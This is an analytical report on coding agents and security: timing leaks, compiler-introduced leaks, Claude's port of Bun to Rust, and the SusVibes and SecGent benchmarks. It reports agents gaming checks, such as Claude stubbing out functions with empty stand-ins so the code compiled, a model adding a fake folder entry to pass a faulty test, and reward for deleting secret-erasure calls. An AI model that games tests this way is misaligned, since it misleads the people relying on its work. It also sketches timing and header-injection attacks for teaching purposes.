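Libraries now offer functions that overwrite memory with zeros and that compilers are not supposed to remove. Microsoft's is SecureZeroMemory, and the GNU C Library has explicit_bzero and memset_explicit. The GNU library's manual page, Sourceware's *Erasing Sensitive Data*, recommends its functions in most situations but notes that they are not thorough, because they clear only the block of memory that the programmer names, and copies of the secret may survive elsewhere. For now, the only way to do better is to write the whole sensitive operation in assembly language, where the programmer chooses each machine instruction.

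These functions stop compilers from removing the erasure, but a coding agent can still edit the source. An agent rewarded for code that passes tests and runs fast gains slightly by deleting a call to explicit_bzero, because the tests still pass and the program does less work. A rule against removing such calls would prevent this, and an agent with no model of people could follow it. But the rule would not protect a program whose author never thought to erase the password.

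### A comparison that leaks through its running time

A program can also give away a secret through how long it takes. Suppose a server checks a 16-byte access code. The obvious method compares the submitted code with the correct one byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch. A slower method always goes through all 16 bytes:

```
diff = 0
for i = 0 to 15:
    diff = diff OR (guess[i] XOR secret[i])
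return (diff == 0)
```

XOR gives zero only when two bytes are equal, and OR preserves any difference found so far. The two ways of comparing codes return the same answer for every pair, so testing their answers can't distinguish them.

A 16-byte code has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and an attacker who learns only that each guess is wrong may have to try all of them. If the comparison stops at the first wrong byte, the attacker can try all 256 values of the first byte and keep the one that takes slightly longer to fail, because the server went on to check the second byte. The attacker repeats this for each later byte until the last, which is correct when the server accepts the code. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Real timings are noisy, but even if each guess takes 1,000 measurements, the attacker could find the code in little over an hour on a server that answers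 1,000 requests a second.

According to *DALC-CT* (2026), Paul Kocher published the first attacks of this kind in 1996, recovering secret encryption keys from the time that calculations took. The main defence is constant-time code, in which no branch (a point where the program chooses between instructions), memory address or variable-speed operation depends on a secret. An agent that optimises for speed has a reason to undo this defence, because the comparison that stops early is usually faster.

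### Clangover

Constant-time source code protects a secret only if the compiler keeps it constant-time. In June 2024, Purnal reported in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* that the Clang compiler had failed to do this for Kyber's reference code. Kyber is an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and ML-KEM is its standardised form. One step turns each bit of a secret message into either 0 or 1,665. The simplest code, "if the bit is 1, use 1,665", would branch on a secret. The reference code instead negates the bit, which gives all zeros or all ones in binary, and combines the result with 1,665 using AND.

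Under several common settings, versions 15 to 18 of Clang compiled this arithmetic, which only tests a bit, into a branch. The results were still correct, but Purnal's demonstration program recovered a secret key in under ten minutes on his laptop by timing complete decryptions. The leak is known as Clangover, after the demonstration code, which NIST, the US standards agency, links to in its vulnerability record.

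The Kyber team changed the code, but in the discussion afterwards, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked whether the fix would fail once someone compiled the program with optimisation across files. Michael Scott posted another function, generated by the tool Fiat-Crypto, that Clang compiled safely for ordinary PC processors but with a branch for RISC-V, another family of processors. Reading the source is therefore not enough to tell whether the function leaks, because that depends on the processor it is compiled for.

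That fix did not end the problem. *Fun with flags* (2025) reports that people still regularly find leaks introduced by compilers, and that newer compiler versions can undo defences that used to work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a new operation for choosing between two values that Clang must not turn into a branch. The operation was still under review in December 2025.

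### Language models that optimise and refactor

A coding agent that speeds up or tidies a program does a compiler's job, but with far more freedom to change the code. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether language models remove code that erases secrets from memory, or break constant-time code, while all the tests still pass. The closest studies cover security more broadly.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rework ten secure pieces of code, each ten times in a row without human corrections. When asked to make a memory-allocation function more efficient, the model's first revision removed the bounds checks that stop a program from reading or writing outside its own block of memory. In another series, when asked to add features to code that checks login tokens, the model added a cache that opened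 a timing leak. But the study doesn't report how many of the reworked programs still passed functional tests, so some may no longer have worked.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) put 24 small programs, each with 5 to 20 tests, through ten rounds of changes. In one condition, GPT-5-Nano made the changes and the system kept only those that passed every test. Even so, 22.9 per cent of the final programs had more security problems than the originals, compared with 12.5 per cent when nothing filtered the changes. The experiment was small and another language model counted the problems, so we can't safely conclude that the tests made security worse, but there is no sign that they helped. The 22.9 per cent figure also covers requests for new features and security improvements, not only optimisation and refactoring.

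One of their examples is similar to the compiler case. Asked to simplify some code, the model deleted a function that checked users' input before it reached a database. The program lost one of its two layers of protection, but security scanners reported nothing new because the other layer, a standard defence against malicious database commands, was still there.

*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) found that repairing code to pass tests can add weaknesses. Attacks on web software written by MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time when the model worked without tests, and 42 per cent of the time when it had tests and passed them all. This is one result for one model. A review, *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (2026), lists security among the problems researchers still need to address.

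These models were trained on a lot of text about attackers, yet they dropped defences that neither the request nor the tests mentioned. A blind agent would probably do no better. Asking for security helped in the study by Shukla and colleagues, where prompts about efficiency led to 124 vulnerabilities and prompts about security led to 38. With a blind agent, someone would first have to translate "make this more secure" into terms that don't refer to people.

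### Writing the attacker into the specification

For timing, that translation exists. The attacker doesn't have to appear in it as a person with motives, only as a list of what someone outside the program can observe. Let T be the sequence of branches a program takes and memory addresses it uses, p its public inputs, and s and s′ any two values of the secret. The program leaks nothing through T if

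T(p, s) = T(p, s′) for all p, s and s′

The early-stopping comparison breaks this rule. It runs its loop four times if the first three bytes of the guess match the secret and the fourth doesn't, but only once if the first byte differs. Checking the rule requires comparing two runs of the program, so a test that checks one answer at a time cannot enforce it. An agent could satisfy the rule without knowing why someone would want the secret.

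Tools can check much of this automatically. TIMECOP runs a compiled program and reports branches and memory addresses that depend on data marked as secret. Because it examines the compiled program, it can catch leaks that the compiler introduced. In a follow-up to Purnal's report, Bernstein said that TIMECOP now ran automatically on 1,307 pieces of cryptographic code whose authors had declared constant-time behaviour as a goal. It can miss leaks in parts of a program that don't run during the check, and it doesn't repair the leaks it finds.

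Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that no algorithm can always determine whether removing dead stores has introduced a new leak, although checking that the results are still correct is quick. They therefore designed a version of the optimisation that never adds a leak. To guarantee this, it may keep some stores that it could safely have removed, and it cannot add an erasure that the programmer forgot.

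Chen and colleagues tried something similar for language models. Their system rejects changes that remove functions with names like "validate" or "sanitize", or checks between users' input and dangerous operations. Together with tests and a security scanner, this cut the share of programs that became less secure to 2.1 per cent, though about a quarter of the requested changes never went through.

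All these methods need someone to specify beforehand what is secret and what an attacker can observe. D'Silva and colleagues propose keywords with which programmers can mark sensitive code, because whether a variable is sensitive depends on its context and no general procedure can decide it. Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Analysis*, a guide for coding agents, has the agent compile the code, look for instructions whose running time varies, and work out which of them handle secrets. According to the guide, "The compilation step is mechanical; the triage step is the work." The list of what attackers can observe also changes. A specification written before Kocher's paper would probably not have mentioned time, and later attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown exploited small timing differences inside the processor.

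In cryptography, people have already done most of this work. Everyone in the field knows that the key is secret, and the tools exist. A blind agent could plausibly maintain an encryption library if its code had to pass those checks on every compiler and processor in use. Ordinary software rarely comes with labels for what is secret. Suppose the addiction clinic's website lets patients sign in by email and, to protect them, shows everyone the same message: "If you are a patient here, we have sent you a link." The page takes a fifth of a second longer for a real patient because it waits for the email to send. An employer can enter a job applicant's email address and use the delay to find out whether she is being treated for addiction. Her address isn't secret, since she put it on her application. A timing checker could flag the difference if someone had marked the list of patients as secret,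 but that person would need to know what an employer might do with it.

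## The port of Bun from Zig to Rust: copying an existing program's behaviour

Few programs have a specification as complete as a sorting routine's, but many replace an earlier program. Programmers regularly port software, which means rewriting it in another programming language while keeping its behaviour the same. The old program can serve as the oracle, and the new one is correct if it behaves the same way.

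This makes porting a good job for an agent with no model of users, because the old program's developers have already made the decisions about people. Suppose the addiction clinic has improved its reminder program over the years. The program now leaves the clinic's name out of every message, sends nothing to a number that has replied STOP, and skips any patient whose record has a flag called no_sms. The clinic added the flag after a patient's husband read her messages. Nobody wrote down the reason, and the receptionist who asked for the flag has left. An agent can still port the program correctly, because it only has to copy the line that checks the flag.

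### Differential testing

The most direct way to check a port is differential testing, which means running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. In an ordinary test, a programmer writes down the expected answer. Here the old program supplies it, so a computer can generate thousands of inputs or replay ones recorded from real use. If X is the set of inputs tried, the port passes when

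new(x) = old(x) for every x in X

At the clinic, a tester could copy 10,000 appointments into a test database, set the same date and time for the old and new programs, and have each write its messages to a file instead of sending them. If the agent had left out the no_sms check, the new program's file would contain extra messages, all for patients with that flag. The tester could trace the fault without knowing what the flag is for.

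The comparison has to ignore some differences, such as random message identifiers. Deciding which to ignore can require knowledge of users because, by Hyrum's law, somebody may depend on almost any of them.

The comparison also tests only the behaviour that the inputs trigger. If one appointment in 5,000 belongs to a patient with the flag, a random sample of 1,000 appointments has an 82 per cent chance of containing none (0.9998^1000 ≈ 0.82). With 10,000 appointments, the chance is still about 14 per cent. An agent that can read the old code does better by finding each condition and writing an input that triggers it, which also requires no knowledge of people.

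### How Claude ported Bun

Bun is a toolkit for building JavaScript programs and running them outside a web browser. It includes a package manager, a test runner and a bundler, which combines many source files into a few. It aims to replace the older Node.js without requiring users to change their code. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, where programmers free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing this caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

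*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, ported the whole program in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is reporting on his employer's product. The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner wanted the Rust version to look like a mechanical translation, with as few changes in behaviour as possible, and planned to tidy it up later.

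Sumner supervised about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. In a typical workflow, one copy of Claude made a change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once.

Sumner and Claude spent about three hours discussing how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Other copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the results in a table. After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. None of the new code worked at first. Claude sorted out which parts of the program depended on which, then worked through the compiler's roughly 16,000 errors. It then got Bun's individual commands to run and turned to the failing tests.

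Sumner describes correcting several problems during the port, and none of the corrections he describes gave Claude information about Bun's users. When copies of Claude interfered with each other's files, he had Claude rewrite the workflow to ban the commands responsible. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, but Sumner didn't accept the stand-ins, and he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

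The main oracle was Bun's existing test suite. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, considers it crucial that the tests were in TypeScript rather than Zig, because the same tests could check both versions. On Linux, the suite made nearly 1.4 million checks in 60,624 tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

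The Zig code was a second reference. During the translation, reviewers compared each Rust file with its original, and Sumner read much of the code side by side. His account doesn't describe a systematic comparison of the two programs' outputs. Prisma, a database company, came closer to differential testing when it ran the same script on the old and new versions to investigate a memory leak. The old version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer who found that the Rust version handled the company's problem cases perfectly. Comparing the two versions could not by itself have shown that the new behaviour was an improvement.

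A port can preserve a rule without the reason for it. Sumner prints one example in both Zig and Rust. TypeScript lets a programmer import something called Foo and then define another Foo in the same file, and Bun accepts this too. In the Zig version, the code's author guesses at the reason in a comment: "Presumably this is because the imports may be type-only." The Rust version copies the rule and the guess. The comment's author wasn't sure why TypeScript's designers had allowed this, but the rule still works for programmers who rely on it.

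Claude has a model of end users, but an agent without one could plausibly have done the same work if it were equally skilled in Zig and Rust. A port that broke a tested behaviour would have failed the tests, whatever the agent knew about people. Where there was no test, accuracy depended mostly on understanding the two languages.

### What the tests missed

By July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig's assert always runs the code inside its brackets, but Rust's debug_assert! leaves that code out of release versions. In one place, that code registered a file for live updates, so in the release version, but not the debug version, some web developers' pages stopped updating properly when they edited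 a file.

Another regression came from a temporary value that Claude never replaced. The Zig version stored long file names in blocks of 2,048 and had room for 8.4 million. The port used blocks of 64, which cut the limit to 270,272, and some real projects reached it. Claude had also copied an old error in counting the blocks, so Bun crashed at the new limit. To avoid any of the regressions Sumner explains, Claude needed to copy the old program more accurately, not to know more about Bun's users.

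Rust's protection against memory errors is also incomplete, because programmers can mark blocks of code as unsafe and use operations there that the compiler cannot check. Sumner says about 4 per cent of the Rust code, some 27,000 of 780,000 lines, was in such blocks in July. Most of these blocks are a single line that calls a C or C++ library or receives data from one. *2026 W20* (kt3k, 2026), a summary of the project's changes, lists a serious memory fault that the team fixed in the week of the merge, while setting up a tool that detects such faults.

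Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that if the test suite couldn't catch the bugs in the Zig code, there is no reason to trust it with a million new lines. He has a point, since the whole suite passed before the merge and evidently missed the regressions. Kelley also calls the new code unreviewed, but Sumner says two copies of Claude reviewed every line, so they disagree partly about whether review by a model counts. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the procedure as serious engineering, citing the trial run, the reviewers and the repeated corrections to the process.

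Kelley's objection would be stronger against a new program than against a port. A port can be worth having even if it keeps some of the old bugs, as long as it adds few new ones. In this case, the Rust compiler and the Zig source also provided checks that the tests did not. By Sumner's count, the Rust version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, though some of those fixes were made after the port.

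In the forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a critic argues that the $165,000 understates the cost of a full rewrite, because the code isn't yet what an experienced Rust programmer would write. The code is like this because the port copies the Zig version so closely. According to *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite* (Liu, 2026), Zig shaped Bun's architecture and data structures, and a faithful port keeps them.

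Claude Code had used the Rust version since June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his own copy. But Claude Code is one program and uses only part of what Bun does. The general release came on 20 August, and more regressions soon turned up. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list at least 15 from version 1.4.0:

- Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less stopped too early.
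- On Macs, Bun couldn't find some addresses that exist only on a private company network.
- A command for deleting a folder and its contents failed, which affected packages such as Prisma's database client.
- Converting certain arrays to text caused an error that broke part of three.js, a 3D graphics library.

The notes don't show how many of these regressions came from the port. According to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), the same release added many features and 1,517 tests from Node.js's suite, so new code may have caused some of the regressions. On 5 September, *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) announced fixes for two more. At least one first appeared in version 1.4.1, so the port cannot have introduced it directly.

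### A C compiler checked against GCC

An agent can also use an older program as a reference without translating its code. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust, without internet access. He reported that the work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code.

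The compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's collection of difficult cases. It could build the Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as several databases and the game Doom.

The kernel was hard to debug because it either worked as a whole or didn't, so all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini therefore compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly, and if it didn't, he could move some of those files back to GCC and try again. When one file is at fault and each attempt rules out half of the remaining files, finding it among 1,024 files takes ten attempts. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents had to do a further search to find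 them.

With GCC as the reference, nobody had to specify the correct machine code for each file. The agents only had to check whether the finished kernel worked, which required no knowledge of its users.

The compiler still had serious defects. It couldn't produce small enough code for an early step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it called GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were buggy, and it failed to build some projects. Even with all its optimisations on, its programs ran less efficiently than GCC's with optimisation off. One agent was responsible for efficiency, but a compiler can pass a check that the kernel works without producing efficient code. New features and fixes also kept breaking things that had worked, which Carlini takes as a sign that the project had nearly reached the limit of the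 model's abilities.

In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Willison summarizes a review by Chris Lattner, who created LLVM. Lattner expects AI to take over much of the rewriting and translating of software, which would make design and long-term maintenance more important. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves. He warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

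### What a copy does not inherit

A port is certain to keep the old program's decisions about people only where a test checks them or the translation is accurate. At the clinic, an agent might drop the no_sms check while reorganising the code. If no test record has the flag, every test still passes and the husband sees the next reminder. Comparing outputs also misses effects outside the output, such as a password left in memory.

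An accurate copy of a program also reproduces its faults. Before version 1.4.1, Bun's function for fetching web pages could check a server's identity against a name that the calling program supplied. In a proxy, which passes on other people's requests, a stranger could choose that name. Bun's notes describe this as an insecure default that matched the behaviour of a Node.js module. An agent comparing the function with that module would have found that they behaved the same way.

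Improvements can also look like faults. One of Bun's tests gives it a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and checks that it reports an error instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. The difference was harmless, but someone had to know that the test was meant to prevent a crash. As with the order of ties in std::sort, a blind agent would have to ask or preserve the old result.

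The old program has no behaviour to copy for new features. Suppose the clinic wants the ported program to phone patients who don't reply to their text messages. The old code shows that a text should leave out the clinic's name, but it has no rule for leaving a voicemail that the whole household can play, or for what to do when a child answers. Even a perfect port wouldn't supply these rules, so someone who understands the patients has to decide what the calls should say.

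## Features in the SusVibes benchmark that pass their tests but are insecure

An agent writing a new feature has no old version to copy. It works from the developer's request, the surrounding code and whatever tests it can run, and these mostly cover people using the software as intended. The SusVibes benchmark measures how often agents write features that work and also withstand misuse. Each of its programming tasks has functional tests and separate security tests, which check that the feature resists inputs an attacker would choose.

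### How old mistakes became new tasks

The name SusVibes comes from "vibe coding", which means describing software in ordinary language and accepting the agent's code with little review. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started the benchmark with about 20,000 records of security flaws fixed in open-source projects. They kept the Python fixes that also changed the project's tests, because tests changed along with a fix can usually detect the flaw.

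Each SusVibes task began with the version of the code just before a security fix, when the feature worked but still had the flaw. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, deleted the feature's code. A second copy wrote a request for the missing feature, under instructions to describe what it should achieve and leave out security. A third copy checked the repaired code line by line for anything that wasn't stated in the request or reasonably implied by it. If it found something, the process started again with a larger deletion.

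The researchers then ran the tests on three versions of each project and kept the task only if the results looked like this:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | fail | fail |
| Feature with the original flaw | pass | fail |
| Feature after the fix | pass | pass |

Some security tests were so specific to the original fix that they would have rejected other safe solutions. Five software engineers looked for such tests and rewrote them where they could, which left 186 tasks from 100 projects. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions change 175 lines on average. The tasks cover 79 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of mistakes that make software vulnerable.

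Every SusVibes task is a feature that a human programmer first implemented insecurely, so the scores don't measure how often agents write insecure code in general. SWE-chat, a study of real sessions discussed later with Replit's agent, covers ordinary use. Knowing about people is not enough to avoid the flaws in SusVibes, since the original programmers presumably knew that attackers exist and still wrote the insecure code.

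### Scores since 2025

In the best-known result, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from May 2025, wrote working features for 106 of the 186 tasks (57 per cent). Only 22 of those features, or 11.8 per cent of all tasks, were also secure. None of the 12 combinations of agent and model that Zhao and colleagues tried scored above 12.9 per cent on security.

These scores are out of date. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools, has since run newer agents on a slightly different set of SusVibes tasks. In June 2026, the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5 led Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported a much higher security score for Claude Fable 5.1. A few days later, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new model scored close behind it.

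| Agent and model | Working (%) | Working and secure (%) | Secure share of working features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0 | 11.8 | 21 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9 | 24.0 | 28 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 34.1 | 42 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 43 |

Agents have improved a lot on both measures, but more than half of the best agents' working features are insecure. The ranking of the top agents may be due to chance, since Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* puts the uncertainty of a score at 2 to 3 points. Endor Labs also has a commercial interest in showing that agents need security tools, although its results for an older agent, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, are close to the original ones (55.3 per cent working and 7.8 per cent secure).

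Models produced some of the secure solutions from memory. The original fixes are public, and *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes models that reproduced them, including long comments and the flaws' official numbers, neither of which appeared in the request. Endor Labs removes such cases from its scores, which cut Claude Opus 5's security score from 46.4 to 32.4 per cent. An agent with no model of people could also memorise fixes, and they would protect the same features in the same projects, but they would be much less useful for a feature that nobody has written before.

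A developer who receives one of these features doesn't have the hidden security tests, so they can't tell whether it is secure. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) calculates that Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions for about $10 each, but having people read everything it wrote in the same run would cost about $7,800.

### Why the request doesn't reveal the danger

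In one task, taken from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, the agent must write a function that checks whether a password matches the stored one. Claude 4 Sonnet's version gives the right answer, but it returns immediately if the account has no usable password. For a user name that doesn't exist, Django runs a password check anyway, so the reply takes longer. An attacker can use the difference to find out which user names exist, much as the employer in the clinic example could find out who was a patient.

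Another task comes from Wagtail, a system for editing websites. The agent has to turn an editor's links into HTML, the code of web pages. The agent's code copies the address of an external link without checking it. This works for links to web pages, but if an address begins with "javascript:", the browser runs the rest of it as code when someone clicks the link. A malicious editor could save such a link, and if an administrator clicked it, the code would run with the administrator's permissions.

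Both requests describe what honest users need, and both solutions provide it. In requirements engineering terms, the specification meets the requirement only under the domain assumption that people will use the feature for its intended purpose. The handbrake assumption failed by accident, but an attacker looks for assumptions like this and deliberately makes them false.

The check that the secure code follows from the request doesn't remove this difficulty, because it allowed reasonable inferences. A reader can infer that link addresses need checking only from the premise that someone might abuse them, and an agent with no model of people lacks that premise. The agents in the benchmark had it in some form and also received a general instruction to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities, but they still missed most of the flaws. An agent without the premise probably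 would too.

### A header with an extra line

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) includes a smaller example of what a secure solution has to get right. The example comes from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks in five programming languages. Each task has functional and security tests.

When a web server replies to a browser, it first sends headers, each made up of a name and a value and ending with a line break. The task is to write a JavaScript function that stores a value from the user in a header, or changes nothing if the value is invalid. The value of one header is either a single language or a list of languages in order of preference, such as "en-US, en; q=0.9".

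Here, in simplified form, are three ways to do it:

```
// 1. No check
header[key] = value;

// 2. Accept only a single language
if (/^[a-zA-Z]{2,3}(-[a-zA-Z]{2})?$/.test(value))
    header[key] = value;

// 3. Refuse line breaks
if (!value.includes('\r') && !value.includes('\n'))
    header[key] = value;
```

Suppose an attacker supplies "en", then a line break, then "Set-Cookie: session=abc123". The first version stores all of it, and the server sends two lines:

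```
Accept-Language: en
Set-Cookie: session=abc123
```

The browser has no way to detect that the second line came from the attacker, so it stores the cookie, a piece of data that the site uses to recognise a visitor. One of the SusVibes tasks, from a tool called Buildbot, has the same flaw. Zhao and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker sends a victim a link that plants a session number the attacker chose. If the victim then logs in to another application on the same domain that accepts this number, the attacker can use it to act as the victim.

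The three versions treat three values as follows:

| Value | No check | Single language only | No line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| en-US | stored | stored | stored |
| en-US, en; q=0.9 | stored | refused (wrong) | stored |
| en, line break, Set-Cookie: session=abc123 | stored (wrong) | refused | refused |

All three would pass a test that used only the first value. Al Mamun and Uddin gave the task to Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download. With a plain prompt, it left out the check in all five attempts. When the researchers added descriptions of possibly relevant weaknesses, it wrote a check that was too strict in four of five attempts. Their proposed method, SecGent, produced code that passed both sets of tests in four of five.

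A specification that rules out both mistakes needs two conditions. Let V be the set of valid values, and let lines(v) be the number of header lines that the server sends after receiving the value v:

stored(v) = v for every v in V

lines(v) ≤ 1 for every v, valid or not

The version with no check fails the second condition, and the over-strict version fails the first. An agent with no model of end users could satisfy both conditions without knowing who would send a line break or why, but someone had to know that an extra line can do harm.

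### Hints, catalogue records and tests

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent what to watch for. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two ways with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In the first, the agent had to choose the most relevant weaknesses from a list of CWE types before writing any code. In the second, the researchers named the right type. Converted into numbers of tasks, the results were:

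| Instruction | Working, out of 186 | Working and secure, out of 186 |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder about security | 106 | 22 |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses first | 93 | 27 |
| Researchers name the weakness | 103 | 28 |

Even when the prompt named the right vulnerability type, the agent wrote only six more features that were secure, and it wrote three fewer that worked. Each setting had one run, so both changes could be partly luck. When the agent chose the types itself, it picked about seven per task, though most tasks have one, and still often missed the right one. It also wrote 13 fewer working features, which is harder to attribute to chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent became better at defending against attacks but sometimes focused so much on security that it neglected requirements or unusual cases.

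SecGent gets better results from the same catalogue with a more elaborate method. Al Mamun and Uddin first had a language model rewrite 944 CWE records in programmers' terms, naming the input, the operation and the consequence. For example, the rewritten record on forged log entries describes a program that writes data from a user directly to a log.

For each task, the same model describes how a programmer might implement the function insecurely. SecGent searches the catalogue with that description because the task itself rarely resembles the record. The header task, for example, doesn't mention line breaks. Searching the original records with the task alone put the right weakness among the top five results for 47 per cent of tasks, compared with 89 per cent for the full method.

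The model first writes one functional test and one security test from the task and the five best-matching records. It then writes the solution without seeing the tests. If the solution fails either test, the model can try to repair it up to twice. SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes more tests than the previous code and doesn't fail any that code had passed. The final scores come from CWEval's own tests, which aren't used in the repairs.

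SecGent raised the share of Claude Sonnet 5.5's solutions that were both correct and secure from 81.2 per cent, for a plain request, to 92.1 per cent. Most of the gain came before any repair, since SecGent reached 89.4 per cent without using the test results. The average for four smaller models rose from 51.7 to 71.6 per cent, so the method doesn't require one of the strongest models.

Al Mamun and Uddin also compared SecGent with Claude Code on 48 tasks they had held out from an earlier part of the study. Both systems used Sonnet 5.5 and made five attempts at each task.

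| System | Correct (%) | Secure (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, told to check that the code works | 94.2 | 87.1 | 86.7 |
| Claude Code, told to make it work and be secure | 88.8 | 91.2 | 87.9 |
| SecGent | 93.3 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

With the security instruction, Claude Code wrote safer functions but fewer correct ones, the same tradeoff that hints produced in SusVibes. SecGent avoided most of that loss of correctness. It beat the better Claude Code setting by 13 attempts out of 240, but these were five attempts at each of 48 tasks, so a few tasks could account for most of the lead. Repeated attempts alone didn't help much. For six of the tasks, none of Claude Code's five attempts without the security instruction was both correct and secure.

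SecGent's success is consistent with the poor results of hints in SusVibes, because the tasks and the models were so different. Each CWEval task involves writing one function, and Sonnet 5.5 solved most of them securely without help. Size makes a large difference even within SusVibes, where Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions were both working and secure in 15.4 per cent of tasks involving one file but only 3 per cent of those involving more than two. In a large project, the dangerous operation may be in a file that isn't mentioned in the request. Al Mamun and Uddin leave such projects to future work, so it is unknown how much of SecGent's gain would remain in them.

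The tests mostly helped restore behaviour that the code should have had anyway. Among the repairs that SecGent kept, 71 turned a bad solution into one that was both correct and secure, and in 66 of these the original code hadn't worked. Some tests did damage because the model had written them wrongly. One test required a list of a folder's contents to include the folder's own name, and the model "repaired" a correct program by adding a fake entry to the list. In the header task, a functional test tried only "en-US", so SecGent accepted repairs that brought back the over-strict check and refused every value containing a space.

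### Agents that test their own work

An agent that already runs tests may still miss these flaws without help. In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave three agents 307 tasks in each of three programming languages. Each task was only a written description, with no existing code or tests, so the agents had to write their own.

Averaged over the three languages, Codex with GPT-5.4 passed all the hidden functional and security tests on 15.6 per cent of tasks, and OpenHands with the same model did so on 6.4 per cent. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 passed them all on 2.9 per cent, less than half that model's rate without an agent. Codex did better than any model that Patir and colleagues tested without an agent.

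These scores are low partly for reasons unrelated to security. The descriptions didn't specify the exact form of the output, and 14 of the 15 functional failures the researchers examined were errors in form rather than calculation. A language model also judged whether attacks had succeeded, though it agreed well with human judges.

Nine of the ten input-control failures examined already had some kind of guard, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words, but the guard didn't cover the attack. If an agent's own test passes, it has no reason to improve the guard, and the same gap in its knowledge can affect both the guard and the test. For example, an agent that doesn't think of absolute paths when it blocks access to files probably won't think of them when it tests the block. An agent with no model of end users would be worse off, because nothing would prompt it to try a hostile input.

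A language model also writes SecGent's tests, but the catalogue specifies which attack to try. This difference probably matters more than who runs the tests. Patir and colleagues limit their conclusion to programs written from a description alone, since an existing project may provide tests and feedback that their agents didn't have.

### How far a catalogue can replace knowledge of attackers

A CWE record contains what other people have learned about attackers. Once it names an input, an operation and a forbidden effect, an agent can use it without representing anyone's motives. For small functions with familiar weaknesses, this seems to be a workable substitute for a model of attackers. The evidence is indirect, because every model in SecGent had learned from human text, including the one that came up with the insecure versions. An agent that had learned only from code might also be able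 to come up with them, since that requires recognising a pattern in a program, but Al Mamun and Uddin didn't test one.

A complete catalogue is less useful if the search misses the right record, as SecGent's did in 13 of the 119 tasks. Related records sometimes still helped, and 64.6 per cent of solutions to these 13 tasks passed the security tests, compared with 47.7 per cent with a plain request. Irrelevant records can do harm. In one task about loading data, working solutions fell from 15 out of 20 to 4 with records about file access.

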